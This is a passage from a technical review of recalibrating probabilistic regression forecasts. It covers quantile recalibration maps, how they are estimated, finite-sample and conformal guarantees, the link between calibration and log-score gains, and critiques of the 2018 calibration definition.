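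They compared the results with two other ways of improving a network's uncertainty estimates. Concrete dropout learns what fraction of units to switch off, and a deep ensemble averages the predictive distributions of several networks, here five. The table gives the calibration error on the test data.

| Dataset | Linear, original | Linear, recalibrated | Network, original | Network, recalibrated | Concrete dropout | Deep ensemble |
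|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.087 |
| auto | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.017 | 0.103 | 0.242 |
| crime | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| kinematics | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| stocks | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.229 |
| cpu | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.166 | 0.147 |
| bank | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.057 | 0.177 | 0.126 |
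| wine | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.207 | 0.096 |

Recalibration lowered the network's error on all eight datasets, from 0.125 to 0.030 on average, and the recalibrated network beat both alternatives on each. The linear regression improved on six datasets and got slightly worse on "mpg" and "bank". Kuleshov and colleagues gave no standard errors or dataset sizes, so it is unclear whether those two increases in error are more than chance. They did not recalibrate the two alternatives, although the method would have worked on them too. They also did not report a log score or CRPS, so the table measures calibration and not the overall quality of the forecasts.

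A larger test used a network that estimates the distance to the object at each pixel of a photograph. Recalibration on all the pixels of the training images cut the calibration error from 0.0550 to 0.0241.

In another test, a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, forecast daily sales of the best-selling item in four Ecuadorian grocery stores. Its inputs were the previous four days' sales, the day of the week and the week of the year. The training data ran from January 2014 to May 2016 and the test data from June to December 2016. The network's average error was between 17.3% and 21.8%, depending on the store. Its original 90% intervals missed most of the outcomes, while the recalibrated ones contained about 90% of them.

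The sales forecasts then went into a simulation of stock control. A program ordered a perishable item in packs of 12, three days a week, to maximise profit over the following 14 days. Each unit cost $1.29, sold for $1.99 and spoiled after five days. An unsold unit lost $1.29 and a missed sale lost $0.70, so the best order depends on the probability of each level of demand, not only the average.

Profit on the test data, averaged over the four stores, was $61,690 with the recalibrated network, $60,894 with the deep ensemble and $60,082 with concrete dropout. The recalibrated network therefore earned 1.3% more than the ensemble and 2.7% more than dropout. Kuleshov and colleagues did not report the profit from the same network without recalibration, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recalibration.

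### A map fitted to the training data

Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting the map on data the model was not trained on. For small datasets, they suggest splitting the data into K parts, training K models that each leave out one part, fitting each model's map on the part it left out, and averaging the K corrected forecasts. In their experiments, however, they fitted the map on the same data as the model and reported no significant overfitting.

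Fitting the recalibration map to a model's training data can make its forecasts overconfident, because its errors are smaller on that data than on new data. Suppose a network predicts a standard deviation of 1, which is correct for new cases, but fits its training data so closely that the training outcomes have a standard deviation of only 0.5 around its predictions. The training PIT values then concentrate around 0.5, and the map fitted to them is Q(u) = Φ(2Φ⁻¹(u)). This map halves the predicted standard deviation, so the recalibrated 90% interval covers only 59% of new outcomes.

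When Utpala and Rai tested isotonic recalibration on ten datasets, calibration error rose on five for networks with dropout and on seven for deep ensembles, mostly the smaller datasets. On a dataset of 8,192 cases, the ensemble's reported error rose from 1.2% to 19.1%. On the largest, with 515,345 cases, it fell from 6.6% to 0.07%. They attribute the increases to overfitting by the isotonic regression, but chance variation in a map estimated from thousands of cases is much too small to explain the rise to 19.1%. More likely, the ensemble's PIT values on its training data were unlike those on new data.

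A recent test gave better results. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, applied the 2018 method to linear regressions and dropout networks on ten datasets, fitting the map on the training data. The overall calibration error fell in all twenty cases, but the forecasts remained poorly calibrated within particular ranges of outcomes. Reserving 30% of the training data for the map gave similar results. Differences between the networks may partly explain why these results differ from Utpala and Rai's. Wessel and Allen, like Kuleshov and colleagues, randomly switched off half of the units, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Utpala and Rai switched off a quarter, and their ensembles did worst.

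### A guarantee for i.i.d. data

The abstract of the 2018 paper describes the procedure as "guaranteed to produce calibrated uncertainty estimates given enough data". In the body, Kuleshov and colleagues add the condition that the data are i.i.d. The UCI experiments split the data at random, which makes the test cases exchangeable with the rest, so a map fitted on held-out cases would carry over to them. The grocery experiment split the data by date, so the guarantee does not cover it.

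A single map could still work if the PIT values were i.i.d., but Kuleshov and colleagues reported no correlograms or other checks of this. Coverage of about 90% over seven months could come from intervals that were too wide in ordinary weeks and too narrow around holidays. The result does show that, for one item in four stores, the network's errors had a similar distribution before and after June 2016.

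Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that recalibration can make the median or another quantile worse if there are too few cases or the data distribution changes. They also note that it makes forecasts less sharp when the original model understated its uncertainty, as the overconfident forecaster does.

### Putting the map inside training

Standard recalibration fits the map after the model has been trained. Training therefore maximises the log score of P, even though the user receives the corrected forecast Q(P). *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) proposes training the network on the log score of the corrected forecast instead, a method it calls quantile recalibration training.

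The corrected density is p(y) q(P(y)), so the quantity that training minimises is the average over cases of

−log p(y) − log q(z), with z = P(y).

The first part is the ordinary training loss, the negative log score. The second part needs an estimate of q that changes smoothly with the network's parameters, because training follows the slope of the loss. A step function has no useful slope, so Dheur and Ben Taieb place a small bell-shaped curve on each PIT value and average the curves. At each training step, they estimate q from the current batch of 512 cases and update the network with both parts of the loss. After training, they fit the map again on separate data, because the network was trained on the batches.

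The second part of the loss is lowest when the PIT values are far from uniform, so it rewards what Utpala and Rai had proposed to penalize. The overconfident forecaster shows why this reward does no harm. Its average loss is 2.92 for the first part and −0.81 for the second, for a total of 2.11. The true distribution also has an average loss of 2.11, so training does not need to change the stated standard deviation when the map will correct it. Training can instead reduce errors that a single map cannot fix.

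Dheur and Ben Taieb tested the method on the 57 datasets from their earlier comparison of calibration methods. Their network predicted a mixture of three normal distributions for each case. They compared the method with the same network after ordinary recalibration, with a network trained under a calibration penalty and then recalibrated, and with an uncorrected network. The uncorrected network was also trained on the calibration cases, so that every method used the same amount of data.

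In the main analysis, the new method had a significantly better log score than the other three, so its benefit appeared in the density at the actual outcomes. All the recalibrated networks had similar calibration errors, lower than the uncorrected network's, and the CRPS did not differ significantly.

Experiments with three altered versions of the method tested where the gain came from. The first version computed the map once before training and then froze it. The second updated the map at every step but ignored its effect when adjusting the network. The third replaced the PIT values in the map with learned parameters. Each had a significantly worse log score than the full method, so the gain did not come only from a better start or a more flexible model.

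The gain depended on how flexible the network's forecasts were. When the network predicted a single normal distribution, the new method had a better log score than ordinary recalibration on almost every dataset. With a mixture of ten normals, it was still significantly better than ordinary recalibration, but its advantage over the uncorrected network was no longer significant. A mixture of ten normals can already take most shapes, which leaves less for the map to correct.

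The method took up to about twice as long per pass through the training data. The extra time depends on the batch size and not on the size of the network, so it matters less for large models. Dheur and Ben Taieb also advise against the method for outcomes that take only a few values, such as wine ratings with seven possible scores, because training can then place very high densities on those values, which improves the log score but worsens the CRPS. They left 13 of the 57 datasets out of the main analysis because more than half of the outcomes in each were among its ten most common values.

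## How should the correction be estimated, and how much data does it need?

A forecaster must estimate the map Q from n past PIT values. Some methods estimate Q directly, and others estimate its slope, the density q. The choice matters most near 0 and 1, because PIT values there come from outcomes in the tails of the forecasts, where past cases are scarce.

### Histograms and kernel estimates of the density

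The simplest estimate of q is a histogram of past PIT values. With ten equal bins, the height of each bin is ten times the share of PIT values in it. The corrected density at y is p(y) multiplied by the height of the bin that contains P(y). This density is usable, but it assumes that q is flat inside each bin, so it jumps at each bin edge.

That assumption fails badly for the overconfident forecaster, whose q rises steeply towards both ends. The lowest of ten bins has a height of 2.6, so the correction multiplies the density by 2.6 below the forecast's 10% quantile. This makes the total probability in that region right, but the density there still has the shape of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Even with unlimited data, the corrected 90% interval is m_t ± 2.07 when it should be m_t ± 3.29, and it covers 70% of outcomes. A hundred bins would raise the coverage to 81%. But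 with 200 PIT values, each bin near the centre would hold one value on average, and more than a third of those bins would be empty, so the corrected forecast would give zero probability to ranges of ordinary outcomes.

A kernel density estimate, the kind that quantile recalibration training uses, avoids bins by averaging bell-shaped curves K centred on the past PIT values:

q̂(u) = (1/(nb)) Σ K((u − z_t)/b)

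The bandwidth b sets how wide the curves are. This estimate assumes that q is smooth, but it is wrong at the ends even when q is perfectly smooth. The average value of the estimate at u = 0 is

∫ (1/b) K(v/b) q(v) dv (over v from 0 to 1).

For a small b, q(v) is close to q(0) wherever the kernel is not negligible, and half of the kernel's area lies to the right of 0, so the average is about q(0)/2. Curves centred just above 0 lose part of their area below 0, and there are no PIT values below 0 whose curves could make up for it.

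If a forecast is already correct, so that q = 1 everywhere, an estimate using a normal kernel with b = 0.05 averages 0.5 at each end and 0.84 one bandwidth inside. The corrected forecast then gives a 3.4% probability to outcomes below the original forecast's 5% quantile. In total, 4% of the probability is lost at the two ends.

Diebold and colleagues explained this bias in 1998 and considered several remedies. One was a kernel that changes shape near the boundary, which Müller proposed in 1993. Another was the histogram, whose bins never cross the boundary. The histogram worked better in their experiments.

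They also saw an advantage in estimating a density on the PIT scale. The economists Robert Engle and Gloria González-Rivera had estimated the density of the shocks, which can take any value. With that approach, the few extreme shocks each produce a separate bump in the tail unless the bandwidth is wider there. A fixed bandwidth on the PIT scale automatically covers a wider range of outcomes in the tails. For a normal forecast, a step from 0.50 to 0.55 covers 0.13 standard deviations, while a step from 0.94 to 0.99 covers 0.77. This works only if the forecasts are already close to the true distribution.

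### Empirical, interpolated and smoothed maps

The empirical distribution assumes nothing about the shape of Q, always runs from 0 to 1, and has no bandwidth to choose. But it has no density. With 200 PIT values, the corrected forecast consists of 200 separate points, each with a probability of 0.5%. One can still compute its CRPS, but Shahroudi and Kull (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* that the ordinary log score does not apply.

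Linear interpolation joins the points of the empirical map with straight lines. In the version that Dheur and Ben Taieb used in their 2023 comparison, the k-th smallest PIT value has height k/(n+1), and the map runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope of the map is a density, but a very jagged one, because two PIT values that lie close together produce a tall spike.

This jaggedness lowers the log score however large the archive is. If the original forecast is correct, the gaps between neighbouring PIT values average 1/(n+1) but vary widely, and the density in each gap is 1/((n+1) × gap). A new outcome is more likely to land in a wide gap, where the density is too low. The expected loss is 1 − γ, or about 0.42, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577. More data make the gaps smaller but no less uneven. An exact correction would improve the overconfident forecaster's log score by 0.81, so the linear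 map would deliver only about half that gain.

Dheur and Ben Taieb also proposed a smoothed map, which replaces each step of the empirical distribution with a steep S-shaped curve:

Q̂(u) = (1/n) Σ σ(100(u − z_t))

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The formula is the cumulative form of a kernel estimate, so it gives a smooth density and has the same problem at the ends. For uniform PIT values, it runs from 0.007 to 0.993 instead of 0 to 1. The effect is small because the curves are narrow. If the original forecast is correct and there are 1,000 past cases, the map lowers the expected log score by only about 0.025.

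### A beta density

A beta density has two parameters, a and b:

q(u) ∝ u^(a−1) (1 − u)^(b−1)

Fackler and King chose this family when they had only a dozen outcomes per commodity. It gives a smooth density from very little data, provided that the true q has roughly a shape the family can take. As u approaches 0, q rises without limit if a is below 1, falls to 0 if a is above 1, and approaches a finite positive value if a equals 1. The parameter b has the same effect near 1.

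In the lower tail, the corrected probability is roughly proportional to P(y)^a. For a normal forecast, this is similar to dividing the standard deviation by √a, so the overconfident forecaster needs a = 0.25 in the far tails to reach the correct standard deviation of 2. A beta density with the same variance as the PIT values has a = b = 0.35, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7. The corrected 90% interval is m_t ± 3.12 and covers 88% of outcomes, much closer to 90% than the ten-bin histogram's interval.

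Small errors in estimating a can greatly change the probabilities of rare events. Suppose the forecast is correct, b is known to be 1, and the forecaster estimates a from 100 PIT values, which gives a standard error of about 0.1. If the original forecast gives an event a probability of 1 in 10,000, the recalibrated probability is 1 in 4,000 when the estimate is 0.9, and 1 in 25,000 when it is 1.1.

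Diebold and colleagues rejected the beta family as too inflexible. A beta density has at most one peak or trough between 0 and 1, so it cannot match the shape that normal forecasts of share returns produced, which was a hump with small peaks at both ends.

| Estimate | Assumption | Density | Beyond the most extreme past PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | q is flat within each bin | Yes, with jumps | The forecast's own tail, rescaled |
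| Kernel density | q is smooth | Yes | About half the true density at 0 and 1 |
| Empirical distribution | None about shape | No | Zero probability |
| Linear interpolation | q is flat between neighbouring PIT values | Yes, but jagged | Probability 1/(n+1) on each side, with the forecast's own tail shape |
| Smoothed kernel map | q is smooth | Yes | A small loss of probability at each end |
| Beta density | q has the beta shape | Yes | A power of the forecast's tail probability |

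### How far the estimated map can be from the truth

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of an empirical distribution at all points at once. Its authors proved it in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. For n independent PIT values,

Pr(largest gap between Q̂ and Q > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the inequality in its solved form. If the chance of error is to be at most δ, the half-width of the band is

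ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. With 200 PIT values, ε is √(3.69/400) = 0.096, and with 2,000 it is 0.030. Halving ε takes four times as many PIT values.

The same limit applies to the corrected forecast, because Q̂(P(y)) differs from Q(P(y)) by no more than the largest gap between Q̂ and Q. If a map fitted to 200 cases gives a 90% probability to temperatures of 25 degrees or lower, the probability under the exact map could be anywhere from 80.4% to 99.6%.

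The band has to hold for every level and every possible Q, so it is wider than the uncertainty at any one level. At a single level where Q is 0.95, the standard error with 200 cases is 1.5 percentage points. But in the tails, even a small absolute error can be large compared with the probability. Estimating a 1% probability to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 cases. The inequality also requires independent PIT values. Dependent cases usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones, which is one reason to use methods such as thinning the archive or estimating q with a Gaussian process.

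If the original forecasts are nearly calibrated, the sampling error can exceed the error that the map is meant to remove. Shahroudi and Kull limit this risk by averaging the empirical map with the identity map, which makes no correction:

Q̂_λ(u) = (1 − λ)u + λQ̂(u)

They apply it to outcomes above a threshold that the user chooses in advance, such as the capacity of a power grid. The map can be estimated only from those cases, so there may be only a handful of PIT values to use. In their simulations, maps without this shrinkage sometimes made calibration worse when very few outcomes had exceeded the threshold. Choosing λ according to the number of such outcomes greatly reduced the harm.

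The best λ depends on how wrong the forecast is. Write D for the error at level u, Q(u) − u, and V for the sampling variance, Q(u)(1 − Q(u))/n. The expected squared error of the shrunken map is (1 − λ)²D² + λ²V, which is lowest at

λ = D² / (D² + V).

For the overconfident forecaster, Q(0.1) is 0.26, so λ should be 0.73 with 20 cases and 0.96 with 200. If Q(0.1) were 0.12, the error would be much smaller, and λ should be only 0.43 with 200 cases. In practice, the forecaster doesn't know D and must choose λ using a rule or separate data. Rumack and colleagues reduced the same risk by mixing several corrections for their influenza forecasts.

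### Outcomes more extreme than any in the archive

If n past PIT values and the next one are exchangeable and no two are equal, each is equally likely to be the largest. The next value therefore exceeds all past values with probability 1/(n+1), and it falls below all of them with the same probability.

| Past PIT values | Half-width of the 95% band | Chance that the next PIT value lies outside the past range |
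|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.304 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.096 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.01% |

The archive shows roughly how often such outcomes occur, but not how far out they lie. Estimating that distance requires the original forecast or an assumption about q.

With 200 cases, the overconfident forecaster's largest miss on the high side is typically about 5.4 degrees. The empirical map gives no probability to anything higher. Linear interpolation gives higher outcomes a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%, which is close to the true 0.35%. But it keeps the shape of the original forecast beyond that point, so outcomes above 5.4 degrees would exceed it by only 0.17 degrees on average, compared with a true average of 0.6. A beta density extends the tail further, and its accuracy there depends on whether the shape fitted to the bulk of the PIT values also holds in the tail.

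### The guarantee under exchangeability

The same ranking argument gives exact coverage for less extreme quantiles. The next PIT value is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps that the n past values leave, so it is at or below the k-th smallest past value with probability k/(n+1).

The overconfident forecaster's five-day record shows why dividing by n + 1 matters. The sorted PIT values are 0.018, 0.097, 0.540, 0.933 and 0.992. The empirical map assigns 4/5 to 0.933, so it places the corrected 0.8 quantile there, 1.5 degrees above the forecast mean. But the next PIT value has only a 4/6, or 67%, chance of being at or below the fourth smallest. Dividing by six instead of five moves the corrected quantile to 0.992, 2.4 degrees above the mean, and raises the coverage to 5/6, or 83%.

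Conformal prediction is a general method for building prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, and it uses this argument. It assigns every past case a score, ranks the scores, and includes in the set all new outcomes whose score is no higher than a chosen past one. Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that quantile recalibration is conformal prediction with the PIT value as the score, provided that the map is

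Q̂(u) = (1/(n+1)) × (number of past PIT values at or below u).

The set for level α then contains every value up to the corrected α-quantile. The rule picks the past PIT value with rank k, where k is (n+1)α rounded up to a whole number. The coverage is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least α and less than α + 1/(n+1). For 200 cases and α = 0.9, k is 181 and the coverage is 90.05%.

If k is larger than n, no past value is high enough and the corrected quantile is infinite. A finite 0.95 quantile needs at least 19 cases, a 0.99 quantile needs 99, and a 0.999 quantile needs 999. The ordinary empirical map always gives a finite answer, but it doesn't have the guarantee. Linear interpolation agrees with the conformal rule at levels that are exact multiples of 1/(n+1).

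The guarantee holds for any model and any Q. The cases need to be exchangeable but need not be independent. However, the guarantee is an average over all the archives the forecaster might have collected. If the cases are independent, the coverage from a single archive of 200 has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points around a mean of 90.05%, so a forecaster with an unlucky archive could have a long-run coverage of 86%. The guarantee is also an average over all forecasts, like probabilistic calibration.

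### Bands of predictive distributions

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, extended this reasoning to whole distributions and to stronger kinds of calibration. They start from any procedure that turns a dataset into forecasts and is calibrated on that dataset. One such procedure is to forecast the dataset's empirical distribution, which is calibrated because an outcome drawn at random from the dataset follows that distribution.

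The next outcome is unknown, so the procedure adds the next case to the data with an assumed outcome, computes the forecast, and repeats this for every possible outcome. The lowest and highest cumulative probabilities at each y form a band. One of the assumed outcomes must be the real one, so the band contains the forecast that the procedure would have issued with the real outcome included. Under exchangeability, the next case is like a random draw from the enlarged dataset, so that forecast is calibrated.

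For quantile recalibration, the lower edge of the band is the conformal map, and the upper edge is higher by 1/(n+1), which is about 0.005 with 200 cases. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz half-width is much larger, at 0.096, because it bounds how far the map from one archive is from Q, whereas the conformal band contains a forecast whose PIT values are uniform on average over many archives.

Allen and colleagues proved that if the procedure is auto-calibrated on its own data, the band contains an auto-calibrated forecast. They also showed that every such procedure sorts the cases into groups and issues each group's empirical distribution as the forecast. Stronger calibration therefore needs more data. If 200 cases fall into ten equal groups, each forecast uses 20 cases, and the band is 1/21, or 0.048, thick. With a method that assumes an ordering, such as higher outcomes for higher values of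 a predictor, the band's thickness depends on the number of similar cases in the archive. In tests on European temperatures and lengths of stay in Swiss intensive care units, both approaches outperformed existing conformal bands.

### The comparison on 57 datasets

Dheur and Ben Taieb's 2023 study was the largest comparison of its time. They used 57 tabular datasets of 135 to 50,000 cases and split each into 65% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing. Two of their networks predicted a mixture of three normal distributions, one trained on the log score and the other on the CRPS. A third predicted 64 quantiles.

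They first tested whether the uncorrected networks were calibrated. They measured calibration error as the average absolute difference between a stated level and the share of PIT values at or below it. For each dataset, they compared this error with 10,000 errors simulated from a perfectly calibrated model. After adjusting for the number of tests, they report rejecting calibration for 11 of the 57 datasets. That count is doubtful because they also report a p-value of zero for most datasets, which should have led to rejection for most of them. Either way, some of the networks were clearly miscalibrated.

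They then compared corrections fitted after training with penalties for miscalibration during training. The corrections were the empirical, linear and smoothed maps and, for the network that predicted quantiles, a related conformal method. The corrections gave significantly better calibration than the penalties for all three networks, but they had the advantage of separate calibration cases, whereas the penalties used only the training data.

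The maps differed more in the log score than in calibration. The linear map made the log score significantly worse, as expected from its jagged density. The smoothed map improved calibration without much loss in the log score.

For the two mixture networks, the penalties gave a better CRPS than the maps. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute this to how they chose the penalty strength, since they ruled out values that raised the CRPS on the validation data by more than 10%. Stronger penalties improved calibration but made the forecasts less sharp. With the network trained on the log score, the penalties improved calibration without significantly harming the log score, the CRPS or sharpness. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore recommend correction after training when calibration is critical, and penalties when the user also wants to protect the scores. Combining the two methods did not significantly improve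 calibration, and it worsened the log score and the CRPS.

### Comparisons since 2023

Time-series foundation models are large networks that forecast a new series without further training on it. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 of them on 42 datasets and compared isotonic regression, a kernel map, histogram binning and Platt scaling as corrections to their forecasts. The table shows how much three of these methods reduced the calibration error at the levels 0.1 to 0.9 for five of the models.

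| Model | Isotonic | Kernel | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5-Base | 62% | 62% | 60% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 51% | 51% | 45% |
| Chronos-2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| TiRex | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Moirai-Small | 9% | 9% | 8% |

Isotonic regression and the kernel map were within one percentage point of each other for all 14 models, and histogram binning matched isotonic regression at the fitted levels. All of them estimate the same curve, and at moderate levels there are enough cases to estimate it precisely. The methods differed mainly at quantiles further out than the fitted levels, where Platt scaling did best. Its S-shaped curve has only two parameters, so fitting it at the central levels also determines its tails.

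The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) applied many regression calibration measures to the same sets of predictions and found that they often disagreed. In the 57-dataset study, a comparison on calibration error alone would not have shown the main weakness of the linear map.

### Reusing training data or holding data out

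The conformal guarantee requires the past PIT values to be exchangeable with the next one, which usually rules out PIT values from a model's own training cases. Allen and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the forecaster fits the model on one part of the data and the map on another. The forecaster can instead refit the model for every possible value of the next outcome, which uses all the data but can take much more computation.

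Wessel and Allen got similar results with and without held-out data, but a dropout network tested on 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa, was a clear exception. They measured its calibration error within five ranges of outcomes. Fitting the map to the training data raised the error from 0.087 to 0.098, whereas fitting it to held-out data lowered the error from 0.051 to 0.027.

Holding data out leaves fewer cases for fitting the model. Wessel and Allen held out up to 2,000 cases for the map, enough to reduce the band's half-width to 0.03. That is a small loss for a large dataset. Their smallest dataset had 768 cases, of which about 170 went to the map, giving a half-width of about 0.10. Averaging over several splits, as Kuleshov and colleagues suggested, is most useful at that size.

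Forecasters who issue predictions over time avoid the choice, because they made each archived forecast before the outcome was known. Wessel and Allen used such an archive for German electricity prices, refitting the map each week to the previous 182 days of forecasts. Even data the model has never seen may differ from future data. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, isotonic maps fitted to calibration windows drawn at random from the whole period cut the error by 67%, while maps fitted to the earliest 20% of windows, the only ones a forecaster would have had at that point, cut it by 37%.

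## Does better calibration make a better forecast?

Recalibration aims at uniform PIT values, but users also want forecasts that score better. For the log score, a single formula connects the two.

### The gain in log score

The corrected forecast gives the outcome y a density of p(y) q(z), where z = P(y). Its log score is higher than the original's by

log(p(y) q(z)) − log p(y) = log q(z).

PIT values have density q, so the average gain is

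∫ q(u) log q(u) du (over u from 0 to 1).

This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Rumack and colleagues proved the formula for cases where the true distribution varies between forecasts, with q as the density of all the PIT values pooled together. The formula holds even if successive PIT values are dependent, as long as future ones have the same pooled distribution.

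The gain cannot be negative. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1. Setting x = 1/q and multiplying by q gives q log q ≥ q − 1, and the right-hand side integrates to zero because q integrates to 1. The two sides are equal only where q = 1, so the gain is zero only if the PIT values were already uniform.

For the overconfident forecaster, who states a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2, log q(z) = 3(y − m_t)²/8 − log 2. The average of (y − m_t)² is 4, so the average gain is 1.5 − 0.69 = 0.81 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1.16 bits. A forecaster who states 2 when the true value is 1 gains only 0.32 nats from the correction, because the log score penalises overconfidence more heavily.

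### The gain as winnings in a bet

Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, interpret the gain as the profit from betting against someone who still uses the original forecast. They start from John Kelly's strategy for betting on horse races. A bookmaker sets the payout on each horse at 1 divided by its stated probability of winning, and the bettor divides all their wealth among the horses in proportion to the bettor's own probabilities. If the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's, the bettor's wealth grows over many races.

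The bets can be on temperatures instead of horses. Suppose the overconfident forecaster divides the possible temperatures into ten ranges that are equally likely under the original forecast, and pays ten times the stake on the range where the outcome falls. The bettor uses the corrected forecast and stakes 26% of their wealth on each of the two outer ranges and about 5% on each of the two middle ones. An outcome in an outer range multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2.6, and one in a middle range cuts it to about half. In the long run, wealth grows by about 30% per bet. With a hundred ranges it grows by about 67% per bet, and as the ranges become narrower, the growth factor approaches 2^1.16, or about 2.24.

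Graziani and colleagues also describe a simpler version, the entropy game, which needs no ranges. After each outcome, the player whose forecast gave it the lower density pays the other the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. Against the overconfident forecaster, the player with the corrected forecast wins an average of 1.16 units per round. This player loses about half the rounds, but never more than one unit in a round, and wins 3.9 units when the temperature is 3 degrees from the forecast mean.

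### How an estimated map can lose

These winnings assume that the player knows q. With an estimate q̂, the average gain is

∫ q log q̂ du = ∫ q log q du − ∫ q log(q/q̂) du.

The first term on the right is the gain from the true map, and the second is the loss from estimation error. The result is negative whenever q̂ is further from q than the uniform density is. If the original forecast was already calibrated, the first term is zero and any correction makes the expected log score worse.

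Graziani and colleagues proved that recalibration never lowers the expected log score, but that expectation is taken over the forecaster's own beliefs about q. They point out that the theorem would hold even if those beliefs were very wrong, so it cannot guarantee a gain on real outcomes. However, their method estimates the gain in advance, with an error range, and the forecaster can check this estimate against later results.

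In large samples, fitting k parameters to n independent PIT values adds about k/(2n) nats to the expected log loss per forecast, or about 1/n for a beta density, which has two parameters. A forecaster whose true standard deviation is 10% larger than stated can gain at most 0.0097 nats per forecast from recalibration. Even if the beta family fits the errors perfectly, the correction therefore needs about 100 past cases before it helps on average. The overconfident forecaster can gain 0.81 nats, so a much shorter record can be enough.

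Rumack and colleagues tested the formula on their influenza archive. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the 27 models' log scores rose by about as much as the divergence of their PIT values fell, as the formula predicts. Almost every model improved, and the divergence fell to nearly zero for all but two, which did worse than a forecast giving every value the same probability.

The results were weaker for three seasonal targets, with only about three-quarters of the models improving: the week the flu season starts, the week it peaks, and the height of the peak. Late in a season the answer is almost certainly known, so the forecasts put nearly all their probability on it and the PIT values are all close to 0.5. Because this pattern looks like underconfidence, a map fitted to those values makes forecasts more confident, which is a mistake for forecasts made before the peak.

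Recalibration also improved the combined forecast of all 27 models. Recalibrating the combined forecast worked better than combining recalibrated forecasts, because an average of calibrated distributions is generally miscalibrated. The improvement was about as large as the gain from making the forecast two days later. Rumack and colleagues recalibrated each season's forecasts using all the other seasons, including later ones, so a forecaster working in real time would have had less data.

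### What one map cannot recover

*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2021) describes how every proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far each forecast is from the actual distribution of outcomes among the cases that received it. The refinement part is the score that would remain if each forecast were replaced by that distribution. It depends on how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently.

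A strictly increasing recalibration map keeps different forecasts different, so the same cases stay grouped together and the refinement part of the score does not change. At best, a single map removes all of the calibration part.

The earlier forecaster always states a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 2 on volatile days and 0.5 on calm days, which occur equally often and at random. The average log score is −1.98. The exact recalibration map raises it to −1.67, but the true distributions would score −1.42. The map therefore recovers 0.31 of the 0.56 nats available. Recovering the other 0.25 would require telling volatile days from calm ones, and neither the forecasts nor the map contains that information.

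### Can uninformative uncertainties pass the test?

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, argue that this limit is a serious flaw in the 2018 definition of calibration, which requires only uniform PIT values. In one experiment, they generated data in which the standard deviation of the outcome varied between 0.1 and 1, and trained a network to predict the outcome. They then gave each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 separate cases, the calibration plot was almost perfect, even though the stated standard deviations were unrelated to the real ones.

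They also constructed a forecaster that is calibrated by the 2018 definition without any recalibration, even though it chooses the width of every forecast at random. The outcome y is standard normal. The forecast is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on 0. Its width is |v|, where v is another standard normal number drawn independently of y. The PIT value depends only on y/|v|, which has a standard Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are uniform, as the definition requires.

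Levi and colleagues propose instead that, among all cases with the same stated variance, the mean squared error should equal that variance. Random widths fail this test. A forecaster who gives every case the same, correct average variance passes it, so Levi and colleagues also report how much the stated standard deviations vary. To correct forecasts, they multiply every standard deviation by one factor s, chosen to give the best log score on separate data. For normal forecasts, s² is the average ratio of squared error to stated variance. For the overconfident forecaster, s is 2, which is the right correction.

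Zelikman, Healy and colleagues (2020, *CRUDE*) argued, in reply to an earlier version of the paper, that the criticism neglects the distinction between calibration and sharpness. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon had asked for forecasts that are sharp as well as calibrated, and Kuleshov and Deshpande recommend judging overall performance with a proper score. The random Cauchy forecasts do worse on such a score, with an average log score of −1.90, against −1.42 for a forecaster who always states the standard normal distribution.

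The objection still holds against anyone who reports calibration error alone, as Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon did in their main test.

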